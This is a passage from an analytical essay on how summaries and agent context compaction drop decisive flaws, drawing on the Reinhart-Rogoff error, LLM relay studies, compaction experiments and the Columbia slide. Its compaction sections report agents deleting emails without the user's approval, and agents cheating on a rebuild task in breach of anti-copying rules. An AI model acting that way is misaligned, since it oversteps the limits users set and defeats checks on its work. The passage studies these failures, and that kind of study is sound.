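Many of these complications came up in a dispute about government debt. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared economic growth with public debt in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. Growth averaged 2.8% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when debt was above 90%. In his 2013 budget plan, which the House of Representatives passed, Congressman Paul Ryan cited only this paper as evidence of how high debt affects growth.

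Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried to reproduce the results and couldn't. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent over their working spreadsheet, and Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, reported that the average for high-debt years should have been 2.2%. They found four problems:

- A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
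- The analysis left out several high-debt years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, although the spreadsheet contained the data.
- Each country counted equally, no matter how many years it had spent above 90%.
- Someone copied New Zealand's average as −7.9% instead of −7.6%.

New Zealand had five years of high debt, with average growth of 2.6%. Excluding 1946 to 1949 left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Because each country was weighted equally, that year counted as much as Britain's 19 years of high debt, when growth averaged 2.4%. The averages for the seven remaining countries were 2.9, 2.4, 1.0, 0.7, −7.9, 2.4 and −2.0, with a mean of −0.1. Changing New Zealand's figure from −7.9 to 2.6 raises the mean to 1.4.

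In the later journal version, Herndon and colleagues recalculated the average with different combinations of the errors. Their figures show what happens if someone repairs only one of the main problems, along with the copying mistake:

| Repair | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | −0.1% |
| Formula only | 0.3% |
| Missing years only | 1.4% |
| Weighting only | 1.7% |
| Everything | 2.2% |

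So the famous spreadsheet slip mattered less than the missing years or the weighting. Fixing only the slip would have left average growth close to zero. Two of the five countries it dropped, Austria and Denmark, never had debt above 90%, so leaving them out did not affect the average.

It is harder to say exactly how much each error contributed, because the errors interact. Any one of the three main problems alone would lower the correct average only from 2.2% to 1.9%. But the missing years and the weighting together would lower it to 0.3%, a much larger drop than the sum of their separate effects. In the original working paper, Herndon and colleagues therefore attribute 1.9 points of the 2.3-point discrepancy to this pair, 0.3 to the formula and 0.1 to the copying mistake.

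One way to split the pair is to introduce the three main errors in each of the six possible orders and average the effect of each. Using the journal figures, this gives the following shares:

| Error | Percentage points | Share of the discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 1.0 | 44% |
| Missing years | 0.9 | 38% |
| Formula | 0.3 | 14% |
| Copying mistake | 0.1 | 4% |

People still remember the episode mostly for the formula. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) attributes the −0.1% to "a basic Excel error" before it turns to other criticisms. Wrong rows in a spreadsheet are easier to explain than an interaction between missing data and weights. Even in an account of a paper's flaws, the most salient flaw may not be the most decisive.

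Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but rejected the other accusations. In their first full reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism* (Institute for New Economic Thinking), they said that the error did not significantly affect their central message. They said they had only just added the New Zealand data and had not checked it, and that they weighted countries equally so that a few with long spells of high debt, such as Greece, would not dominate the average. In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they added that they had also left out Spain in the 1960s, when its debt was low and its growth fast, and that including it would have strengthened their result. They also stressed that their paper had reported a median of 1.6% for high-debt countries, and that medians are less sensitive to outliers. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013)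 argued that most of the difference comes from the weighting, which he considers completely normal.

The defence of the weighting is reasonable. Herndon and colleagues accept that 19 years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year, because a country's growth is related from one year to the next. But equal weighting makes the missing years matter more, because it gave New Zealand's one bad year a seventh of the total. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, kept their own weighting and restored two of New Zealand's missing years. The average rose to 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which historical data they used for New Zealand. The median became 1.9% or 2.5%, compared with 2.9% for countries with debt between 60% and 90%. Herndon and colleagues cite only the 2.5%, which makes the remaining gap look smaller.

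Whether the errors overturn the paper depends on which claim the reader took from it. The missing years were decisive against the claim that growth collapses once debt passes 90%, even if equal weighting was the right choice. But none of the errors was decisive against the weaker claim that growth tends to be somewhat lower in heavily indebted countries, because the corrected average is still lower when debt is above 90% (2.2%) than when it is just below (3.2%).

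A government deciding whether to cut debt to raise growth faces a different problem, which is that slow growth also causes debt, because tax revenue falls and spending rises. Supply Side Liberal's *After Crunching Reinhart and Rogoff's Data*, a column by economists, makes this point, which undercuts the argument for cutting debt however carefully anyone calculates the averages. Herndon and colleagues set the issue aside by assuming, for their replication, that debt affects growth.

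## The argument that compression discards decisive flaws

A detail can be decisive and still be hard to miss. If several patients die in a drug trial, almost any summary will mention the deaths. So the difference between salience and decisiveness doesn't by itself show that summaries lose flaws. Getting there takes an argument with four premises:

1. A summary has limited space.
2. Summarizers fill that space with the most salient content.
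3. Decisive flaws tend to have low salience.
4. Readers can't recover what the summary leaves out.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, summaries lose decisive flaws more often than they lose other content. The loss matters because of premise 4. A reader who could spot the gap would check the source.

### Limited space and low salience

A summary has limited space by definition, but the exact limit is usually a choice. The official could have asked for 200 statements instead of 30.

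Premise 2 is nearly true by definition. It adds something to the definition only because salience is fairly stable, as Trienes and colleagues found when models summarized the same text more than once.

Competition for space also matters. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous message and a request to pass on the important parts. Some of the texts gave four arguments about a policy, such as whether to allow apartment buildings in areas zoned for single-family homes. Two of the arguments were ones people readily think of, such as housing costs, while the others were valid but less obvious, such as lower emissions from cars.

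When all four arguments shared a text, the final messages kept 25% of the key ideas from the familiar arguments and 14% from the less familiar ones. When each argument appeared alone, the gap nearly disappeared. The messages kept 34% of the emissions argument's key ideas when it appeared alone, but 14% when it shared a text. Across both policies, sharing a text reduced the share of key ideas kept by an average of 15 percentage points for the less familiar arguments and 3 for the familiar ones. That difference could be due to chance because there were only eight arguments, although the gap within the shared texts is clear. This suggests that even when a model is able to pass a point on, it may drop it if a more familiar point could take up the space.

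Premise 3 is the one that could easily be false. The best reason to believe it is that researchers who know about a fatal flaw usually fix it, abandon the study or discuss the problem at length. The flaws left in a finished report are mostly ones that its authors thought harmless or never noticed, so they get a brief, flat mention or none at all. A summarizer that follows the authors' emphasis will give these flaws little space.

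Compression tends to discard decisive flaws, but not always. Some are in the headline, as when researchers claim a cure after testing 12 people. A summary that gives the number of participants includes the flaw, even if the summarizer didn't recognize it.

### The chance that a flaw survives

The official's summary keeps 30 of 600 statements, so a randomly chosen statement has a 5% chance of being kept. Its odds are the chance that it is kept divided by the chance that it is dropped, which is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1 to 19. A flaw with one fifth of those odds (1 to 95) has about a 1% chance of being kept. A flaw with ten times those odds (10 to 19) has about a 34% chance.

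| Odds compared with a random statement | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.0% |
| The same | 5% |
| 10 times | 34% |
| 19 times | 50% |
| 171 times | 90% |

These multipliers are illustrative, and nobody knows the right one for the sentence about missing scores, but the table shows that most of the official's problem comes from premise 1. A flaw of ordinary salience is left out 95% of the time, and a flaw with ten times the usual odds of inclusion is still missing from about two summaries in three. Even someone who rejects premise 3 entirely could therefore decline to rely on a 5% summary to report a flaw.

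If premise 3 is true, asking for a longer summary helps less than one might hope. A summary half as long as the report would include a random statement half the time, but it would include a flaw with one fifth of the usual odds of being included only one time in six.

Summarizing twice makes a decisive flaw even less likely to reach the official. Suppose the researchers cut their report to 120 statements, and the official's assistant then cuts those to 30. The first step keeps 20% and the second keeps 25%, so a random statement still has a 5% chance of reaching the official. A flaw with one fifth of the usual odds at each step has a 4.8% chance of surviving the first and a 6.3% chance of surviving the second. Its overall chance is 0.3%, less than a third of its chance with a single summary of the same final length.

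The same effect helps content that summarizers tend to keep. A statement with ten times the usual odds at each step survives 55% of the time, up from 34%. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) similarly warns that biases too small to matter in one output can grow as models rework each other's text.

The calculation applies the full penalty again at each step, which may be too pessimistic for long chains. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 facts from a news article and found that most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the messages settled at about nine facts. Once a message is stable, it loses little when passed on, but a summarizer that has to cut 120 statements to 30 can't pass them all on.

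All of this applies only to stated flaws. For the bug and the missing comparison, there is no statement to keep.

### Uncertainty absorption

Organizations faced the problem in premise 4 long before LLMs. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called it "uncertainty absorption" when people draw inferences from evidence and pass on the inferences without the evidence. For example, a clerk might read a stack of letters from shops and tell the manager that demand is falling. The manager can check whether this fits with other news but can't check the inference itself, so mostly has to decide how far to trust the clerk. March and Simon pointed out that this gives influence to whoever draws the inferences.

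The official is in the same position as the manager. The summary gives the average gain without the assumption behind it, and because it mentions 1,000 pupils, the official can't tell from it that a quarter of them have no June score.

The news article that Ghafouri and Ferrara used is a good test of this because it contains both a plan and a reason to doubt it. A city will spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. A councilman who voted against the plan calls the timeline unrealistic, says the budget is likely to increase, and points to a parks project that went 40% over budget. Over 100 steps, the article shrank from 195 words to about 50. The city's name always survived, and sums of money usually did. Claims, hedges, quotations and percentages mostly disappeared, with about half of the claims and hedges gone after a single step. The councilman's objection consisted almost entirely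 of those four kinds of content, so a typical reader at the end of the chain would know what the city planned to spend but have little idea why anyone doubted the figure.

Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked the model to rewrite the last message for a human reader. This recovered almost nothing, which is unsurprising because the model could no longer see the article. Across their experiments, people rated the transmitted texts as more polished and credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

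Losing hedges did not always make a text sound more confident. In another experiment, ten texts about artificial sweeteners initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 10-point scale of assertiveness, and after 100 relays they all scored around 4.4. Cautious texts became bolder and overconfident ones more moderate, which is still bad for a reviewer because a shaky finding and a solid one end up sounding much the same. But these experiments used only one model and far more relays than most summaries go through.

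A reader might reason that a good summary would have mentioned any serious flaw. How much this is worth depends on how often summaries actually do. Suppose, as before, that there is a 10% chance of a flaw, and that the summary mentions none:

| Chance that the summary would mention a flaw | Remaining chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 34% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 9.9% |

An official who expects summaries to report 90% of serious flaws will think a report is almost certainly sound if its summary mentions none. If summaries actually report only 1% of serious flaws, the official has learned practically nothing from the lack of any mention.

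Premise 4 is weaker when readers can go back to the source. An official who asks how many pupils took the June test will have the answer in a minute, but the summary gives the official no particular reason to ask.

### When the question comes after the summary

AI agents often work under a stricter version of premise 4. An LLM can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task an agent periodically replaces its working history with a summary (compaction). The full history may still be stored, but the agent normally works from the summary because rereading everything would be slow and expensive.

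Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, model one round of compaction as a game between the agent and an adversary who stands for whatever the agent will need to know later. In the Context Selection Game:

1. The adversary chooses a set of items, such as error messages or design decisions, each with a size.
2. The selector looks at the items and keeps a subset that fits within a budget.
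3. The adversary asks a question without having seen which items the selector kept.
4. The selector scores between 0 and 1, depending on how well the subset answers the question.

Suppose the selector can keep 30 of the report's 600 statements, and each question requires one particular statement. The statements' chances of being kept add up to 30, so they can't all be higher than 5%. An adversary who knows how the selector works will ask about the statement with the lowest chance. The selector's best defence is to choose uniformly at random, which gives every statement a 5% chance. Any preference for salient statements worsens the worst case, because it pushes the chance of some other statement below 5%.

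An LLM that writes a summary has more freedom than a selector, since it can rephrase and combine items. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as the Context Generation Game, in which the agent may write any message that fits the budget. Their main theorem is that the smallest budget for compaction equals the one-way communication complexity of an older problem in computer science. In that problem, Alice has some data, Bob has a question about it, and Alice must send Bob a single message without knowing the question. The complexity is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with a given error rate. If Alice needs a million bits, no summary of half a million bits can achieve that error rate, however well an LLM writes it.

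Free writing sometimes saves space. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that in one case a selector needs log₂ *n* times as much space as a writer, where *n* is the number of possible items. With 1,024 possible items, a writer can use one bit for each to mark whether it is present, or 1,024 bits in total. A selector that keeps whole items at 10 bits each needs 10,240 bits.

Some questions can't be answered reliably from a summary much shorter than the full record. Suppose an agent has recorded which software packages a project uses, and someone later asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with security holes. The list could name any package, so a summary that always gives the right answer needs roughly as much space as the full record. A reviewer of flawed work has a similar problem, because one assumption among hundreds may turn out to matter and nobody knows in advance which.

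Tirmazi and colleagues also tested a real system, Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that, after compaction, it would only have to say whether particular addresses had been on the list. With the full list available, it got 2% of the answers wrong. After compaction, it got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% wrong in three runs, which is no better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this kind of question, would have got about a third wrong in the same space. The model's summaries described what was typical of the list, such as fake PayPal pages, Wikipedia articles and sites about Canadian hockey, although it had been told that the questions would be about individual addresses. This was one system on one unusual task, and newer models may do better.

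The worst case is too pessimistic for most reviews, because nobody picks flaws in order to defeat the summarizer. Tirmazi and colleagues also consider questions drawn from a known probability distribution, which lets the summarizer prepare for the likely ones. For example, if officials often ask who missed the test, the summarizer can keep that answer. The worst case is more realistic when authors want to hide something. An author who knows what summarizers tend to keep can state a doubtful assumption only once, in dull words, late in a long paper.

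### Whether bad news survives better

One objection to premise 3 is that people pay attention to bad news. A flaw is bad news about a report, so perhaps summarizers keep it.

There is some evidence for this. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015), one person read six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute, and discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The study ran 15 of these chains. Negative statements faded more slowly than positive ones. By the fitted curves, the tenth person made about 24% as many negative statements as the first, and 11% as many positive ones.

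The sense that triclosan was dangerous persisted, but most of the reasons for it were lost. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, and only three reached the end, all distorted. When Moussaïd and colleagues sorted the information by topic, such as side effects or personal anecdotes, they found no significant difference in how fast each kind disappeared.

A vague alarm such as "There were some problems with the data" could still help the official, because it is a reason to investigate even if it leaves out what went wrong. This weakens premise 4 as well as premise 3, since a worried reader knows to go back to the source. However, people also shifted the message towards their own opinion. Those who saw more risk tended to drop reassuring statements, and those who saw less tended to do the opposite, though the correlation was modest (0.25). A summarizer who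 already believes the report may likewise drop its caveats.

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) found similar preferences in an early version of ChatGPT. They had it summarize a text, then summarize its own summary, then summarize that one. One text described a new running shoe. ChatGPT kept far more of the statements about threats, such as a strap that could cause sprained ankles, than of the other statements. The estimated advantage was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means keeping everything. Statements that were merely negative, such as that the fabric might smell, had an advantage of only 0.07 over neutral ones. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so the preference can appear without a long chain.

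This helps with flaws that sound dangerous, but many don't. "We assumed that scores were missing at random" sounds neutral, and a reader has to know some statistics to find it worrying. Acerbi and Stubbersfield also found that ChatGPT kept slightly more information that fitted gender stereotypes than information that went against them. If models generally favour expected information, they would be more likely to omit a flaw that makes a report unlike a typical sound one.

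Results from other experiments are mixed. When Ghafouri and Ferrara had Gemini relay social media posts about a change of job, the emotional intensity of the most emotional version fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a 7-point scale. This suggests that Gemini might pass on a warning but make it sound less urgent. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reports that ChatGPT's retellings kept the overall emotion stable. It suggests that models may retain negative content selectively while adding content that balances it.

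People don't always favour warnings either. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, participants could send their neighbours signals of danger or safety, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that false reassurances reached more people in the first round of a similar game, but that true warnings did better once the players had some experience. Sending a signal is very different from summarizing a report, but these results count against a general rule that bad news spreads better than good news.

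### When the majority view is right

Leaving out unusual content can also be sensible. Suppose the official asks for a summary of 100 studies of reading programmes, and 99 of them agree. The study that disagrees has low salience and is probably wrong.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models when this works. In the model, a question has two possible answers, and an AI summary reports whichever answer most papers give. Each careful paper is right with probability *q*, above one half, independently of the others. If *q* is 80%, the majority of 11 such papers is right 98.8% of the time, and this approaches 100% as more papers are added. A dissenting paper is then not decisive, because a reader who knows about all the others should stay with the majority. This weakens premise 3 for summaries of many independent sources, since most of what they drop would not have changed a well-informed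 verdict.

The result depends on the papers being independent. In Kuhle's model, a share *s* of the papers adopts the answer of the same AI, so they are all right or all wrong together. When the AI is wrong, only the careful papers can be right, and those that are make up (1 − *s*) × *q* of the total. They are a majority only if *s* is below 1 − 1/(2*q*). With *q* at 80%, the threshold is 37.5%. Below it, a summary of a large literature is almost always right, and above it the summary repeats the AI's answer even when that answer is wrong.

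The threshold falls if an AI also reviews the papers and favours those that agree with it. If it accepts every paper that shares its answer but only a fraction *r* of the others, the threshold becomes 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)), so accepting half of the dissenting papers lowers it from 37.5% to 16.7%. If the AI accepts fewer than a quarter of them, its answer wins even when nobody used it to write a paper. Kuhle therefore recommends that summaries also draw on papers that no one has reviewed, because when the AI is wrong, the papers it rejects are right.

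A single report resembles the papers that copied an AI much more than the careful ones. Twelve statements in the reading report may repeat the average gain, but they all share one assumption, so they amount to one vote. The model also counts papers without regard to their reasons. A paper that finds a bug in the code behind the other 99 should count for more than one vote, but a summary that follows the majority would leave it out.

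### Which flaws people remember

The examples that make premise 3 seem obvious may be unrepresentative. People retell the story of Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet error partly because it is surprising that such a small slip got so far. The many bad papers that editors reject after reading the abstract rarely become well known.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 reports each have a decisive flaw, which is obvious in 900 of them and obscure in 100. Early reviewers catch 95% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the obscure ones, so they miss 45 obvious flaws and 90 obscure ones. Anyone who studies the missed flaws will find that two thirds are obscure, although only a tenth of the original flaws were.

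This weakens premise 3 as a claim about flaws in general. It is much less reassuring to someone who reads a summary after others have checked the work, because that reader faces the 135 remaining reports. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, since the most obscure flaws may still be undiscovered.

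## A wrong assumption stated once

Of the three flaws in the reading report, the assumption about missing scores should be the easiest to keep, because a summarizer only has to copy a sentence. The summarizer might still delete that sentence, or shorten "the 750 pupils with both scores gained 6 points" to "pupils gained 6 points", which keeps the result but drops the limit on it. Or it might keep the sentence but put it where the official would see no reason to care about it.

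### Deleted sentences

Some of the best measurements of deletion come from AI agents, and they concern instructions rather than assumptions. Like the assumption, an instruction can appear once in a long text and affect everything after it.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study "side constraints", which limit how an agent may pursue a task without changing its goal. One of their experiments imitates an incident from February 2026, when an agent deleted the emails of a Meta employee who had told it to confirm before acting. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". Once the agent's history passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read), the system replaced it with a summary. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

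Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). This evidence is weaker than 100 independent sessions would provide, because the sessions share 20 summaries, each continued in five ways. The missing instruction also doesn't fully explain the deletions, since the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user repeated the instruction after compaction.

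In a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 instructions, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form", and inserted them one at a time into long records of chats, tool use and online research. On average, only 17% survived compaction. That average includes two methods that don't write summaries, one of which just keeps the last five turns, and both preserved almost nothing. Averaging the published rates separately gives about 9% for the open models and 50% for GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model tested. GPT-5.4-mini's results ranged from 7% to 98%, depending on the compaction prompt and the kind of record.

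Wording and location made a large difference. These are the results for one open model, gpt-oss-120b, on records of tool use:

| Instruction | Kept |
|---|---|
| Plain wording, at the start | 24% |
| With "For the rest of this session", at the start | 36% |
| With "This is an important constraint", at the start | 38% |
| With both phrases, at the start | 37% |
| With "For the rest of this session", in the middle | 57% |
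| With "For the rest of this session", at the end | 80% |

Wang and colleagues think later instructions do better because they are closer to the request for a summary, which comes last. Repetition also helped, mostly over the first ten mentions and little after about 30. An assumption in a report usually has neither advantage, because researchers state it once, in plain words, probably in a methods section far from the end.

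Instructions also survived more often in shorter records, with as many as 90% surviving in records of only 10,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length regardless of record length, so the compression ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell from about 5% for the shortest records to 0.6% for the longest. A summary at the official's ratio of 5% can therefore preserve a single unusual sentence quite reliably. But at that ratio, an instruction with a 90% survival rate has 171 times the odds of surviving that a random statement has, so the models must have treated these instructions as highly salient. They may not treat a sentence like "We assumed that scores were missing at random" as equally salient.

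### Goals survive better than rules

An agent can lose its instructions without appearing to do any worse. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave agents tasks long enough to need repeated compaction (*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). In one, the agent had to rebuild software from its documentation and a copy it could run but not read. The prompt had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't write anything derived from the original.

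Compacting more often barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because the summaries kept the goal and progress and the agents could reread their own files. But those files did not contain the rules. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the summary prompt had asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary was based on the one before, so a lost rule was unlikely to return.

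GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. These omissions don't explain why agents cheated, since the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating might instead cause the omissions, because an agent already breaking a rule may be less inclined to write it down.

They also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, or about 75% according to a second LLM judge. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

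This is much better than the 17% that Wang and colleagues found. Artificial instructions don't fully explain the gap, because when they tested 126 real constraints from software projects, no compactor kept more than 29%. That test used only open models and simpler methods, while the sessions in the other study came from Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. Better models probably account for some of the difference.

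Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue, and that rules are needed "only to continue correctly". This fits Kintsch and van Dijk's deletion rule.

None of these experiments tests whether a summarizer keeps a wrong assumption. An assumption might survive less often than an instruction, because an instruction is addressed to the agent and some compaction prompts specifically ask for constraints. But it might survive more often, because many of the inserted instructions were unrelated to the surrounding text, whereas the assumption about missing scores belongs with the report's main result, and because most of the summaries were far shorter, relative to their sources, than the official's.

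The percentages don't apply to flawed reports, but summaries of them probably lose information in the same order. The official needs the 6 points to decide, but not the assumption.

### Claims that lose their limits

A generalization can be harder to notice than a deletion, because the summary still contains a sentence on the subject. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, gives an example. The conclusion of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people was that weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. A doctor reading that wouldn't learn that the result covered only 26 weeks, and would see a claim of safety that the trial's conclusion didn't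 include.

Peters and Chin-Yee had models summarize 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They classified a conclusion as "generalized" if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category without any quantity or limit, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people studied
- recommended an action

The odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. In their summaries of full articles, the odds were 6.7 times as high as in the articles, and 4.85 times as high as in human summaries of the same articles (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts write for other experts, so a university press office might not have done as well.

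Asking for accuracy made things worse overall. One prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, and this raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9. Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 had generalized conclusions to begin with. These are the numbers for some of the models' summaries of those abstracts:

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
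|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt never mentioned scope, and a claim can be too broad without looking inaccurate.

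Grawitch makes the fair objection, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, that what counts as a mistake depends on what summaries are for. The study counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader claim, but few verdicts depend on tense. It also didn't check whether other evidence justified the broader claims. The figures therefore include many changes that wouldn't affect a reader's decision, along with some that would.

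Still, a phrase that is harmless to one reader can mislead another. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) report that laypeople, scientists and LLMs differ in how they interpret unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". A researcher might take "the programme raises reading scores" as shorthand for a result in one group of pupils, while the official takes it as a prediction for the whole district.

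### Tests on newer models

The newest models in that study date from early 2025. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested five 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and people rated human summaries as more faithful to the source than any model's. But the ratings didn't separate omitted limits on a claim from other errors.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, come closer, although they measure certainty instead of scope. A change from "may cause" to "causes" counts as an increase. They had models rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings as news, and another model judged which version sounded more certain. Here are the results for the largest model they tested from each company:

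| Model | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

Newer models don't all overstate findings. GPT-5.4 weakened them twice as often as it strengthened them. News style may explain some of the changes.

Five smaller models also worked on 500 whole abstracts, in tasks that included summarizing. Depending on the model, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched to the source, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These results are closer to what the official needs to know, but the scoring method for whole documents has so far been checked less thoroughly than the one for sentences.

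Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate and to preserve certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the share of news rewrites that changed certainty from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction about certainty removed the overall bias towards overstatement, and even then the models made many errors in both directions.

The two studies had different results with another remedy, reducing the randomness in a model's choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting randomness to zero cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%, whereas Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty, mostly increases. Scope and certainty may respond differently, but the results don't justify assuming that this setting makes a summary safe.

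Sometimes a paper's limits are missing from the text a model is given to summarize. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used one LLM to rate how strongly papers stated their main results. In some fields, the LLM rated the results as more strongly stated in the abstract than in the discussion section. A summarizer that can't get past a paywall may have only the abstract to work from.

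### The last line of a slide

A decisive sentence can also appear unchanged in a summary and still have no effect. In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the astronauts were in orbit, engineers from Boeing, a NASA contractor, assessed the damage and presented their findings on slides. The shuttle broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

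One slide had the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The title is hard to follow but sounds reassuring. It meant that the engineers' model had tended to overestimate the damage that foam did to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The last line, at the lowest level of the nested bullet points, gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The piece that hit Columbia was therefore 640 times as large as those in the tests that the title was based on. A line just above included the warning that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database", but not what this meant for the crew.

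The size comparison is an undercutting defeater because it removes much of the reason to think the wing was safe. A retention test would count the comparison as kept, because anyone who looks for it can find it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board included the slide in its 2003 report, along with a critique by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. In a passage quoted by *NYT Magazine* (2003), the board found it easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide without realizing that lives were at risk. In *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science*, Tufte goes further and blames the software. He argues that engineers should write technical reports instead, and notes that a second NASA review group reached the same conclusion in 2005.

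There are good reasons to doubt that the slide was decisive. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also described an organization that had come to tolerate foam strikes without enough engineering justification, and safety staff who failed to speak up. In an account reproduced by The Cynefin Co, Linda Ham repeatedly said at a management meeting on 24 January 2003 that the foam posed no "safety of flight" concern, and she cut off an engineering manager, Don McCormack, while he was presenting the uncertainties. If she wouldn't listen to those doubts in person, a clearer slide might not have changed her mind.

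The slide was also about tiles, while the board concluded that the foam had broken a panel on the front edge of the wing. Managers who understood the last line would have had good reason to investigate, but they wouldn't have learned what was wrong.

Tufte's criticism of this slide seems right. Titles and indentation show readers what to treat as important, and the slide gave the most prominence to a reassuring conclusion and the least to the best reason to doubt it. The case against PowerPoint itself is weaker. An engineer can also bury a warning in a footnote of a technical report, and nobody tested whether the same managers would have decided differently after reading a report instead.

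Position also affects whether LLMs use a sentence in their input. Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between two responses, only one of which followed the user's instruction. It chose that response 46% of the time without the instruction and only 65% of the time with the instruction at the start of a full record of tool use, but 98% of the time when the instruction came after a short summary, immediately before the question. If people respond similarly, a summary that puts the assumption right next to the 6-point gain could help the official more than all 600 statements would.

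## A bug that no sentence describes

A summarizer might help the official by putting the assumption about missing scores next to the 6-point gain, but can't do the same with the bug, because no sentence mentions it. To report that the code takes each June score from the wrong row, the summarizer has to work out what the faulty line does and notice that the researchers intended something else.

### Why summaries describe the purpose of code

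Most people who ask for a summary of code want to know what it is for, and the easiest places to find this are the names and comments. But these describe what the programmer meant the code to do, and a bug is a difference between that and what the code does. A summarizer that relies on names and comments will therefore tend to describe the code as if the bug weren't there.

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) measured how much LLMs rely on names in code by replacing them with uninformative ones and changing nothing else. With the original names, GPT-4o recognized one program as the game Minesweeper. Without them, it described line by line how the program updated a grid, and never identified the game. Its average score for summaries of programs like this fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. On competition puzzles, where programmers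 mostly use very short names anyway, GPT-4o's score only fell from 73.4 to 70.1. Summaries are scored on whether they capture the program's purpose, so line-by-line description counts as a failure, though a reviewer looking for a wrong row number might prefer it.

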